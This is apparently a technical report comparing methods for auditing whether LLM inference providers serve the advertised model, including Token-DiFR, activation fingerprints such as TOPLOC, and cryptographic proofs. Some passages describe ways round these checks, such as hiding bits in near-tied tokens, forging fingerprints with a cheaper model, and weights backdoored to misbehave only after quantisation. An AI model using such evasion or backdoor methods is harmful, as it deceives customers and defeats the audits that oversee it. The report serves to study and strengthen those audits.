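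| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7065 / 0.5474 | 0.5930 / 0.5105 | 0.8708 / 0.6737 | 0.5048 / 0.5000 |
| 100 | 0.9776 / 0.7915 | 0.8317 / 0.5372 | 0.9999 / 0.9976 | 0.5284 / 0.4994 |
| 300 | 0.9993 / 0.9768 | 0.9218 / 0.5866 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 0.5561 / 0.4977 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 0.9786 / 0.7177 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 0.6235 / 0.4975 |
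| 3,000 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 0.9976 / 0.9302 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 0.7016 / 0.4975 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 0.7688 / 0.4975 |

Karvonen and colleagues claim in the paper's abstract, and again in a later abstract for ICML 2026, that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. The table supports this only for the AUC over all thresholds, which is 0.9993. In the region below 1% false positives, where an operator would set the alarm, the AUC is 0.977, and reaching 1.000 required 1,000 tokens.

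The restricted figures are easier to interpret as detection rates. Karvonen and colleagues do not give their formula, but the lowest value in the table, 0.4975, is exactly the minimum of the usual one:

restricted AUC = ½ × (1 + (d − 0.005) / 0.995),

where d is the average detection rate at false-positive rates between 0 and 1%. If they used this formula, 0.977 means that the check caught about 95% of 4-bit batches on average in that region. For the 8-bit KV cache, it caught about 44% with 1,000 tokens and 86% with 3,000, although the AUCs over all thresholds were 0.979 and 0.998.

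Faults were easier to detect on the two smaller models. Batches of 100 to 500 tokens were usually enough to find 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, but finding an 8-bit KV cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for general use.

These token counts may be somewhat too low for a single long answer. The tokens in each batch came from many different answers, but neighbouring tokens in one answer tend to be similar. Three hundred consecutive tokens of boilerplate code, for example, might contain hardly any positions where a fault could change which token is chosen.

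### Why a small temperature error is hard to see

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the restricted AUC for temperature 1.1 never rises above chance. At 1,000 tokens or more it is at its minimum, so the check caught essentially none of these batches while keeping false positives below 1%.

One reason is that a wrong temperature produces very small margins. Suppose the reference uses temperature T and the server uses T + d. If the server picks token s where the reference would have picked r, then s must have had the higher sum on the server:

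ℓₛ + (T + d)·gₛ ≥ ℓᵣ + (T + d)·gᵣ.

Rearranging this shows that the margin, (ℓᵣ + T·gᵣ) − (ℓₛ + T·gₛ), is at most d × (gₛ − gᵣ). With d = 0.1, a difference of 3 in the noise allows a margin of at most 0.3. In the three-token example, a server at temperature 1.5 has sums of 5.3 for A and 5.35 for B, so it serves B. The verifier scores this as 0.1, the same as a rounding error.

The measured scores fit this argument. Excluding filtered tokens, only one token in a thousand had a margin above 0.21 when the temperature was 1.1. For a correct server on A100s, one in a thousand had a margin above 4.02, because changing the GPU had an unusually large effect on this model. A threshold high enough to pass the A100 server therefore also passed the server with the wrong temperature.

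The A100 server would also explain why the AUC over all thresholds rises to 0.77 while the restricted AUC stays at its minimum. The pool of correct servers contained four vLLM configurations. If large batches from the faulty server scored higher than those from three of these configurations and lower than those from the A100 server, the AUC would be 0.75.

Filtered tokens provide some evidence of a wrong temperature. On Llama 3.1 8B, their share rose from 0.04% to 0.85% at temperature 1.1. This suggests the server applied the temperature before top-p and so kept more tokens, although the algorithm printed in the paper filters first.

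When the server and the verifier used the same GPU type, software and split across chips, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect temperature 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B as well. Cross-entropy detected it even with the broader pool, because a higher temperature directly raises the share of unlikely tokens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore suggest computing several scores side by side, which adds little computation once the verifier has the logits.

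### How much more text cross-entropy needs

Karvonen and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantisation. Most of the variation in cross-entropy comes from the text itself, because a correct server sometimes serves a likely token and sometimes an unlikely one. Cross-entropy cannot separate this random variation from the effect of a fault. Token-DiFR uses the seed to calculate the randomness and subtracts it.

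For Llama 3.1 8B, changing from correct weights to 4-bit weights raised the average cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.56. The scores of individual tokens had a standard deviation of about 0.95, so the standard error over 1,000 independent tokens is 0.95/√1,000, or 0.03, and the shift is two standard errors. The same change raised the average Token-DiFR margin from almost 0 to 0.04. The margin had a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives a standard error of about 0.007 over the same number of tokens, so the shift is six standard errors.

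Cross-entropy would need about nine times as many tokens to do as well, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. This calculation is rough, since it uses rounded averages and leaves out filtered tokens, but the result falls within the estimated range. More text does not help detect some faults, such as a wrong seed. A different seed produces different tokens from the same probabilities, so the average cross-entropy on Llama was 0.51 with the wrong seed, the same as for correct servers.

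A provider can also deliberately offset the rise in cross-entropy from 4-bit weights by lowering the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with the 4-bit model's temperature set to 0.89. On Qwen3-8B, average cross-entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.37, in line with the 0.37 or 0.38 of correct servers. The average Token-DiFR margin rose instead, from 0.05 to 0.06, because the server now had the wrong temperature as well as the wrong weights.

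On Llama the adjustment went too far, and the average cross-entropy fell to 0.46, well below the 0.50 of a correct server. The researchers' detector flagged only high scores, so it did little better than chance, but a verifier who also looked for unusually low cross-entropy might have noticed. The result on Qwen3-8B is better evidence that the adjustment can match a correct server's average.

Token-DiFR leaves a provider much less freedom, but where two tokens are nearly tied, the provider can still choose either one and blame rounding. If this happens at 1% of positions, a 1,000-token answer contains about ten such choices, enough to hide about ten bits. Cankaya argues for exact replay partly because an adversary could exploit this freedom, for instance to send hidden messages.

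### What seed sharing requires of a provider

Token-DiFR adds nothing to the provider's computation and needs no extra data for each token. But the provider must let customers set a seed for each request, and the verifier must know how the server turns that seed into noise. vLLM meets both requirements because it gives each seeded request its own random-number generator and its sampling code is public. The earlier release of *token-difr* can check sampled text from vLLM, but the user has to supply the temperature, top-k, top-p and seed that the server used.

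A provider with its own sampling code would have to share it, and the verifier would need a separate program to check that provider. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts of open-weight models adopt a common sampling method, or at least offer one as an option. Without such a standard, the current *token-difr* package audits providers only at temperature 0. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which presents a way to audit providers from returned text alone, also lists shared seeds as a method that requires the provider's participation.

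The customer should choose the seed, or the provider should commit to it before the request arrives. Otherwise, the provider can read the prompt, try many seeds and keep the answer it prefers, and that answer will pass a replay. If only auditors send seeds, however, a dishonest provider could recognise the test requests.

A provider that logs its seeds can check past traffic. Karvonen and colleagues emphasise in their later abstract that, with synchronised seeds, a verifier can go back and test any logged request, even if nobody planned a check when the server answered.

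### Other ways of drawing a token

Some software, including Hugging Face Transformers, uses inverse-transform sampling instead of Gumbel-max. It draws one random number u between 0 and 1, adds up the tokens' probabilities in vocabulary order until the total exceeds u, and serves the last token added. In the three-token example, A covers the range from 0 to 0.58, B the range from 0.58 to 0.97, and C the rest. If u is 0.60, the server should produce B.

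The Token-DiFR formula does not apply here, because there is no noise to add to the logits. Karvonen and colleagues propose a score based on how close u came to the served token's range:

score = log( Φ((Cₛ − u)/σ) − Φ((Cₛ₋₁ − u)/σ) + ε ),

where Cₛ₋₁ and Cₛ are the two ends of the range, σ is the typical size of the numerical noise and ε is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The formula treats u as slightly uncertain and calculates the probability that it belonged in the served token's range. A score near 0 means close agreement, and a very negative one means a large disagreement.

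Suppose σ is 0.01 and the server produced A. Since u is about two standard deviations past the end of A's range, the probability is about 3% and the score is about −3.5. If the server had produced C, u would be 37 standard deviations from C's range, and only ε would keep the score finite. The verifier may have to adjust σ for each temperature, because temperature changes how much an error in the logits affects the probabilities.

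With this method, a small change in one token's probability from rounding moves the boundaries of the tokens after it in the vocabulary. The server may then switch to a neighbouring token in the vocabulary, which can be an unrelated word with a quite different probability. With Gumbel-max, rounding can only swap tokens whose sums were nearly equal.

For samplers too complicated for a formula, Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simulation. The verifier adds small random errors to the reference's logits, runs the provider's sampling procedure with the shared seed, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times with different errors. The score is the logarithm of the share of trials that produced the served token. To save time, they added errors to only the 100 highest logits and excluded the other tokens.

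The simulation often performed almost as well as the exact likelihood, and it works with any sampling procedure that the verifier can run. However, 1,000 trials are too few to distinguish a token that rounding would produce once in 100,000 attempts from one that rounding could never produce.

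## Comparing internal states instead of tokens

A token score gives no evidence at a position where the server and the reference pick the same token, even if their computations differed. Suppose a faulty server gives a token a probability of 0.90 and the reference gives it 0.87. Both will usually pick that token, but the log-probabilities are −0.105 and −0.139. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations for each token, together called the hidden state, and the model computes all its logits from them. Coarser weights or a compressed cache change many of these activations slightly at every position, so a verifier that can compare them gets some evidence from every token.

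The server has to record its activations as it generates the answer. In bf16 they take 8,192 bytes per token, compared with 4 bytes for a token id, so verification methods use a much smaller record called an activation fingerprint. The verifier replays the served text, computes the same kind of fingerprint from the reference's activations, and measures how far apart the two are. The verifier doesn't need the sampling seed, because it already has the tokens. A provider that saves states from several layers can also use them to find where a fault begins.

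### TOPLOC: keeping the largest values

*TOPLOC* records only the activations with the largest magnitudes because small ones are more likely to change between correct runs. A small activation is often what remains after two large numbers nearly cancel, and rounding can turn that remainder into exactly zero. *TOPLOC* tests this on the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers by comparing each activation's exponent (the power of two that sets its scale) between two computations. Among the 128 largest activations for each token, about 99.5% of exponents matched, and only 17 of 256,000 differed by more than one. Among all 4,096 activations for each token, more than 16,000 of about 8.2 million exponents differed by at least 100.

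The method has four steps:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the server finds the 128 largest activations and their positions in the hidden state.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the position as x and the activation as y, and saves the polynomial's coefficients.
3. During the replay, the verifier finds the reference's own 128 largest activations and evaluates the saved polynomial at their positions.
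4. The verifier compares the results with the reference's activations and rejects the record if they differ too much.

The polynomial saves space because a position and a value together take 6 bytes, while a coefficient takes 2. With only two points, it would be a straight line. If the largest activations were 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7, the line would be y = 4 + 2x, and the server would save 4 and 2. A verifier whose largest activations are also at positions 3 and 7 gets back 10 and 18. If its second-largest activation is at position 5 instead of 3, it gets 14, which is unrelated to the server's activation there. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic so that the polynomial adds no rounding errors. Each record takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

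TOPLOC compares the exponents and mantissas of floating-point numbers separately. In bf16, 5 is 1.25 × 2². Its exponent is 2, and its mantissa, which stores the fraction 0.25 in units of 1/128, is 32. The next number up has the same exponent and a mantissa of 33. But a harmless rounding step from the number just below 8 to 8 changes the exponent from 2 to 3. TOPLOC therefore allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ. Where the exponents match, the mantissas may differ by at most 10 on average, with a median difference of at most 8.

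In TOPLOC's own tests, these limits separated every correct run from every altered one. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B, with A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, different ways of splitting the model, and three attention kernels. At most 28 exponents differed between correct runs, compared with at least 125 when the server used a different model and at least 67 when it added the hidden instruction "Always praise tacos". Checks against a 32-bit reference also rejected every answer generated in bf16. However, the developers chose the limits after examining the same error statistics, so these results do not show how the limits would perform on new hardware or models.

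Quantisation was harder to detect. In preliminary experiments, answers generated with 8-bit numbers differed only slightly from bf16 answers, and the developers thought a verifier might need matching hardware and attention kernels to tell them apart reliably. They did not test a compressed KV cache. They also found that mantissa errors grew moderately with a token's position in the answer, whereas Chu and colleagues found that the cache's distance from the reference stayed roughly constant. A verifier may therefore need to allow larger errors for later tokens in long answers.

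### Activation-DiFR: a random projection

Karvonen and colleagues propose a fingerprint that uses all the activations. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed, unrelated to the sampling seed, to generate a random matrix P with k rows and D columns, where D is the size of the hidden state and k is much smaller. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For each recorded token, the server multiplies its activations a by P and saves the k results. The verifier does the same with the reference's activations â and calculates the Euclidean distance

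d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

For example, suppose there are four activations and two saved numbers. Let the rows of P be (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), and let the reference's activations be (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 3.0). The first saved number is (2.0 − 1.0 + 0.5 + 3.0)/2 = 2.25, and the second is (2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 3.0)/2 = 0.25.

| | Activations | Fingerprint | Distance from reference | Distance before projection |
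|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 3.0) | (2.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0 |
| Correct server | (2.0, −1.0, 0.6, 3.0) | (2.30, 0.30) | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Faulty server | (2.4, −0.8, 0.3, 3.4) | (2.65, 0.05) | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The projection shortened both distances by the same factor, so the faulty server is still about six times as far from the reference as the correct one. The factors match exactly because the example was chosen that way. In general, a random projection multiplies the squared distance by k/D on average, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that distances keep roughly their original proportions if k is large enough. The result varies more from one difference to another when k is small. The typical variation in the squared distance is about 50% at k = 8 and 25% at k = 32. The projection also removes some differences entirely. For example, if the first activation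 had risen by 0.3 and the third had fallen by 0.3, both saved numbers would have stayed the same. An accidental fault is very unlikely to produce only such differences across many tokens.

With k = 8 and 4,096 activations, the projection adds only about 33,000 multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model itself. But the provider has to modify the server to calculate and save the fingerprints, whereas Token-DiFR works on an unmodified server.

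### How few tokens are enough

Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation-DiFR in the same experiment as Token-DiFR. They obtained the following AUCs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, first over all thresholds and then only at false-positive rates below 1%.

| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9911 / 0.6658 | 0.9206 / 0.5115 |
| 2 | 0.9997 / 0.9854 | 0.9507 / 0.5706 |
| 4 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 0.9836 / 0.6999 |
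| 8 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 0.9982 / 0.9294 |
| 16 | 1.0000 / 1.0000 | 1.0000 / 0.9984 |

By the formula in the previous section, a restricted AUC of 0.9294 means the check caught about 86% of faulty batches. For the 8-bit KV cache, it needed 8 tokens to do this, while Token-DiFR needed 3,000. For 4-bit weights, the check did better with two tokens than Token-DiFR did with 300. As with Token-DiFR, the abstract's claim of an AUC above 0.999 with two tokens holds only when the AUC is calculated over all thresholds.

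This makes it possible to check individual answers, because almost any answer has at least sixteen tokens. Token-DiFR usually has to combine thousands of tokens from many requests, so it can show that a batch contains a fault but not which answers were affected. However, the sixteen-token batches also mixed tokens from many answers, so sixteen tokens from one short passage may provide less evidence.

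Karvonen and colleagues also calculated how much data the server has to save to detect an 8-bit KV cache. They took windows of 32 tokens, varied how many tokens had a fingerprint and how many values each fingerprint held, and found the combination that reached a given restricted AUC with the least data. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B in bytes per token, with the reference always running on an H200.

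| Target AUC | Activation-DiFR, server on H200 | TOPLOC, server on H200 | Activation-DiFR, server on A100 | TOPLOC, server on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.312 | 1.438 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 | 0.438 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.281 | 0.562 | 7.25 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 30 | 54 |

On matching GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed half as much data as TOPLOC. On different GPUs it needed 44–86% less than TOPLOC, but the change of GPU increased the data both methods needed by far more than choosing TOPLOC over Activation-DiFR did. At the strictest target, Activation-DiFR needed 80 times as much data with an A100 server as with an H200. A provider with several kinds of chip could therefore reduce the data needed more by keeping a reference on each kind than by switching fingerprinting methods.

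Karvonen and colleagues, who invented Activation-DiFR, made this comparison, and it tests a fault that the TOPLOC paper left for future work. They helped TOPLOC somewhat by training a detector for each setting instead of using its fixed limits, which they consider unsuitable for detecting quantisation. They also counted each saved value as one byte, while TOPLOC normally uses two. Using two bytes for both methods would double both sizes but leave their ratio the same.

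### Log-probability records

A server can save log-probabilities instead of activations. Karvonen and colleagues describe LOGIC, a 2025 scheme that records the 20 highest log-probabilities at a sample of positions. The verifier replays the text and compares the recorded values with the reference's. In the example at the start of this section, the comparison would show the difference between −0.105 and −0.139 even though both computations chose the same token.

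Many serving engines can already return a few log-probabilities per token, so recording these needs fewer changes to the server than saving hidden states. If a token id takes 4 bytes and its log-probability 2, the top 20 take 120 bytes per position, or about 4 bytes per token if the server records one position in 32. A top-20 record doesn't show changes that affect only less likely tokens.

### Why a sampling bug passes

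All three kinds of record show that a forward pass of the model on the text produces the recorded values, but not that the server chose the tokens correctly. If a sampling bug makes the server produce a Thai word in an English answer, the replay feeds the same word to the reference, so the reference's activations still match the server's. These checks would also have missed Anthropic's top-k bug, which occurred after the logits were computed.

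The experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B confirms this. For a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1, the restricted AUC of Activation-DiFR stayed between 0.506 and 0.508 at every batch size, which corresponds to catching about 2% of faulty batches. The AUC over all thresholds was 0.85 to 0.88. Neither fault changes the forward pass on a given text, so this higher figure probably reflects differences between the GPUs in the honest pool, which Karvonen and colleagues warn can affect their detectors.

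TOPLOC notes that a dishonest provider could exploit this gap by writing the answer with a cheap model, running the finished text through the advertised model in one pass, and saving the genuine fingerprints from that pass. The provider can run this pass as prefill, which costs roughly a fifth to a third as much as decoding, so forging a fingerprint costs less than running the correct model normally, contrary to what Karvonen and colleagues argue. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much to run as the advertised one, the fraud costs roughly 30–43% as much as honest decoding, although the provider still needs enough memory for the advertised model.

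Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using Activation-DiFR together with Token-DiFR when a verifier needs high confidence. The fingerprint detects small errors in the forward pass from a few tokens, and the token score tests whether the server picked those tokens with the agreed seed. Text from a cheaper model would fail this test, because that model would often choose different tokens.

### IMMACULATE: auditing a model the auditor cannot see

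The methods so far require the verifier to run the model, which an outside auditor cannot do if the weights are secret. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider does the recomputation itself and proves to the auditor that it did so correctly, an approach known as verifiable computation. The proof reveals the result but not the weights.

Before the audit, the provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model, which prevents it from switching models later. While serving, it saves its logits and commits to them with each answer, as described in the section on recording requests. A variant that saves only the positions of the top-ranked candidates reduces storage to about 1 KB per token.

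If the auditor asks for a proof, the provider runs the request again at full precision. This run follows the original's choices of experts as well as its tokens. The proof then reports how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at each step. One of the measures is the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

If the server gives three tokens probabilities of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, and the full-precision run gives them 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the distance is ½ × (0.08 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 0.08. The proof also confirms that the served tokens follow from the saved logits and the seed, so this scheme can detect sampling errors. But the server chooses the seed after it sees the prompt, so it can try several seeds.

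IMMACULATE's developers compared correct bf16 servers with servers that used 8-bit numbers, and with servers that replaced a large model with a smaller one from the same family. Distances above 0.1 were rare on correct servers:

| Model | Correct bf16 server | 8-bit server | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% of steps | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
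| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested |

The auditor flags a request when too many of its steps exceed such a limit. With a very strict threshold, the check caught 42–99% of requests answered by a smaller model, but only 1.3–10.3% of those answered with 8-bit numbers. The developers argue that this is enough if the auditor sends many requests. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those. An auditor that checks 3,000 requests a day can then expect three alarms a day. If it rejects the provider after four alarms in one day, it has about a 35% chance of doing so each day and will almost certainly do so within a month.

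This argument depends on false alarms being much rarer still. The developers estimate a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 by fitting a curve to the highest scores from correct servers. Their evaluation set had only 1,500 requests, and no correct request raised an alarm. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, they would have had a 22% chance of seeing no alarms. At that rate, an honest provider would average three alarms a day and fail the audit as often as the cheating one. An auditor would need a much larger test on correct servers before accusing anyone.

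Serving became 0.3–1.0% slower. Proving a request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it on a GPU, which is practical only because the provider has to prove so few requests.

The paper's abstract describes IMMACULATE as working without trusted hardware, but the prototype runs its proofs inside Intel's TDX, a protected area of a processor designed to prevent tampering by the machine's owner. The auditor therefore has to trust Intel's hardware, although the provider does not need special GPUs. The scheme also assumes that the provider wants to save money, cheats on at least a tenth of its traffic, and cannot recognise the auditor's requests. The published hash proves only that the provider used the same model each time. An auditor who never sees the weights cannot tell from the hash whether that model is the one advertised.

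### TensorCommitments: checking without a GPU

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for customers who may know a model's weights but have no hardware that can run it. The method lets them check selected parts of the computation.

The provider runs the model and treats the activations from its layers as points on a polynomial. TOPLOC does this too, but its polynomial has one variable, and using several makes the calculation much faster. For 4,096 points, the calculation took 4.1 seconds with one variable and 0.125 seconds with two. The provider then evaluates the polynomial at a secret point, using public parameters that hide the point's coordinates. This produces a short commitment, which the provider sends with the answer. For longer conversations, a tree structure combines many commitments into one.

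Only then does the customer choose which layers and values to inspect. The provider reveals the values with short proofs that they match the commitment, and the customer recalculates selected values from their inputs and the published weights, allowing a tolerance for rounding. The provider cannot adjust its activations afterwards to suit the questions. It can still commit to wrong activations from the start, and the customer will notice only if it inspects one of the wrong values. The probability of detecting an error in a given layer is at least

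p × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ),

ignoring the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography, where p is the probability that the customer inspects the layer, ρ is the share of its values that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k is the number of values inspected. If p is 0.5, ρ is 5% and k is 20, this comes to about 32%. Inspecting more values in the same layer can never raise it above 50%.

The method favours checking layers whose weights suggest that a change there would strongly affect the output. A provider that knows this rule can tamper with other layers without ever being caught, but in Baser and colleagues' tests of the rule, only 4% of attacks both escaped detection and changed the output. When layers were chosen purely at random, 20% of attacks escaped detection, and 11% both escaped and changed the output. The method can also combine the two rules so that every layer has some chance of being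 checked.

For a LLaMA2-13B answer that took 10.2 seconds to generate, the provider needed another 99 milliseconds (0.97% of the generation time) and the customer needed 12 milliseconds (0.12%) without a GPU. Each answer required 880 bytes of communication, after a one-time download of 81 MB. The provider's overhead also stayed below 1% on newer Qwen and Gemma models.

Baser and colleagues report that their method detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. For 4-bit weights, the detection rates were 90% and 62%. This comparison again comes from a competitor, and it includes attacks designed to preserve the largest final-layer activations, the only ones TOPLOC records. On the prompt changes from TOPLOC's own paper, the two methods performed about equally well. The targeted attacks still show a weakness in single-layer fingerprints when a provider knows which values the verifier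 will compare.

The customer has to trust whoever created the public parameters, because anyone who knows the secret point can forge proofs. Several parties can create the parameters together to reduce this risk. The method also misses errors within the rounding tolerance. The inspections cover only the model's layers, so the customer needs another way to check the sampling.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

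A zero-knowledge proof can establish that every step of a computation is correct without revealing the weights or relying on special hardware, but it is slow to create. The most commonly cited system, zkLLM (2024), takes 986 seconds to prepare a commitment and then 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B. According to Baser and colleagues, checking the proof takes about 4 seconds. *TOPLOC* lists the 803 seconds as checking time, but both Baser and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues give it as proving time. Karvonen and colleagues also cite zkTorch (2025), which needs about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. Estimates for a complete answer depend on how many proofs it needs. *TOPLOC* assumes one per token, which gives 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for 2,000 tokens, while Baser and colleagues count the 803 seconds once for the whole inference. Even 803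 seconds is too slow for routine serving, though a provider might accept it for a few audited requests. According to *IMMACULATE*, such systems also restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on GPUs. The proof then applies to a converted version of the model, so a provider that serves the ordinary bf16 version would still need a statistical check to show that the two agree.

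## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

A correct server rarely matches the reference on every token, so the verifier has to decide how much disagreement to allow. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a study of error checks for matrix multiplication, points out that this problem does not arise in whole-number arithmetic, where any difference is an error. In floating-point arithmetic, a threshold that is too low flags healthy hardware, so the verifier has to measure healthy hardware to find how low the threshold can go.

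### Calibrating on correct servers

The verifier can set the threshold in four steps, which broadly follow the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues:

1. It runs every configuration that it accepts as correct on trusted hardware and scores the tokens against the reference.
2. It divides the scores into two sets.
3. On the first set, it chooses a pooling rule, which turns many token scores into one batch score. For example, it might cap each score at the 99.9th percentile and take the average. If it also has output from deliberately faulty servers, it can test which rule detects them best.
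4. On the second set, it draws many batches of the size it will use in practice, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

The two sets must be separate because the rule that performs best on one set does so partly by chance. If the verifier chose the rule and set the threshold on the same data, the real false-positive rate would probably be above 1%. Karvonen and colleagues divided their data token by token, so both halves contained tokens from the same answers and were not fully independent. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), which presents a method for detecting compromised servers, avoided this by keeping all the tokens from an answer in the same set. For each model, it used 125 answers to choose the rule, another 125 to measure how often correct servers trigger it, and 250 for testing.

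A single threshold for several configurations can produce too many false alarms for one of them, even when the overall rate is low. If one configuration supplies 10% of the calibration batches, 10% of its batches could exceed the threshold while the overall rate is only 1%. To avoid this, the verifier can calculate a threshold for each configuration and use the highest. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing outside providers, does this.

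Calibration also requires 299 new sound batches without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, according to the formula for how many requests to replay. At 1,000 tokens per batch, that is about 300,000 tokens. With less data, the verifier can assume a worse rate than it observed to allow for the uncertainty. For example, *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, queries the reference a second time, measures how often the new answers differ from the stored ones, and uses a 99% upper confidence limit on that mismatch rate.

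### Which configurations count as correct

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the faults the check could find depended on which configurations were accepted. The table gives Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR margins for this model, measured against a reference on one H200. The margins exclude filtered tokens, which are counted separately in the last column.

| Server | Average margin | 99th percentile | Filtered tokens per 10,000 |
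|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Split across four H200s | 0.00 | 0.10 | 11 |
| Split across four A100s | 0.00 | 0.10 | 12 |
| One A100 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 11 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 0.06 | 2.26 | 24 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.02 | 0.52 | 40 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 | 114 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40 |

Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Transformers runs from the main honest pool for differing as much as an 8-bit cache, but kept the single A100 even though its 99th percentile was also higher than the cache's. The type of GPU cannot fully explain the A100's result, because the same model split across four A100s stayed close to the reference. They could not tell whether the model's mixture-of-experts design or the serving software caused the variation. An operator who finds an outlier like this should investigate it before accepting it, since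 it might be a real fault.

When the pool was widened from the reference configuration alone to all the vLLM configurations, the average margin no longer revealed the temperature error. Adding the Transformers runs made the 8-bit cache hard to detect too. Wrong seeds and 4-bit weights were still detectable with any of the three pools. The choice of pool hardly mattered for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

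A matched environment is therefore the most sensitive option, but a provider with several kinds of server needs a reference for each. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler method. The verifier keeps one reference, makes one small change to it, such as using an 8-bit KV cache, and measures how much the scores shift. It then accepts shifts up to that size and flags larger ones.

This tolerance band doesn't require a list of every chip and engine a provider might use. But because it accepts as much deviation as an 8-bit cache causes, providers can use such a cache without declaring it. The band may also be too narrow for some correct servers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it would have flagged the Transformers runs. Karvonen and colleagues mention a temperature of 1.1 as another possible perturbation, but in the table it hardly changes the margins except through filtered tokens, so a band based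 on it could flag the A100 server.

| Calibration | What the verifier has to run | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Matched environment | A reference for each kind of server | False alarms when the provider changes its hardware or software |
| Honest pool | Every accepted configuration | One noisy configuration hides small faults |
| Tolerance band | One reference and one altered copy | Accepts real faults of the same size as the deliberate change |

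### Who decides what is benign

Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether a difference between implementations is acceptable, and users will reasonably disagree. A customer who paid for 16-bit inference may object to an 8-bit cache even if the answers are just as good, while an engineer looking for bugs may be happy to ignore it.

The verifier could instead base the threshold on how much an error harms output quality. *Calibrating the Checksum* describes earlier work on hardware errors whose thresholds allowed a 0.5% fall in accuracy and a 0.3 rise in perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy). Such a threshold suits an operator who mainly cares about quality, but it would not protect the customer who paid for 16-bit inference, because a provider could make undeclared changes that save money and stay within the limit.

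The provider and the verifier should agree on the accepted configurations before they see any scores. Otherwise, a provider that fails the check can argue that its configuration belongs in the honest pool used to set the threshold, and adding it would raise the threshold enough for the provider to pass.

The pool must also use the precision the provider advertises. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a 2026 conference abstract, tested Token-DiFR against an attack that alters a model's weights so that the model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously after quantisation. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged even honest 4-bit servers as adversarial. This happened with three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of malicious behaviour.

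The score correctly reflected the difference between a 4-bit server and a full-precision reference, but the test was meant to find altered weights, not quantisation. When the researchers instead compared each 4-bit server with a baseline at the same precision, all the false positives disappeared, and the test still flagged every altered model they tried. The abstract doesn't give the number of models or tokens tested, so it is unclear how low the false-positive rate is.

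### Detecting the GPU instead of the fault

Hardware differences can be mistaken for faults. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the honest pool combined several GPU types and configurations, but every faulty server ran on a single H200. Scores such as cross-entropy differ slightly but consistently between GPU types, so a high score could be due to the H200 rather than a fault.

Suppose half the sound batches come from A100s and average 0.50, and half come from H200s and average 0.51. The faulty server also runs on an H200, and its fault has no effect on the score, so its batches average 0.51 too. With very large batches, random variation almost disappears, so a faulty batch always scores higher than a sound A100 batch, and higher than a sound H200 batch half the time. The AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though the score contains no information about the fault.

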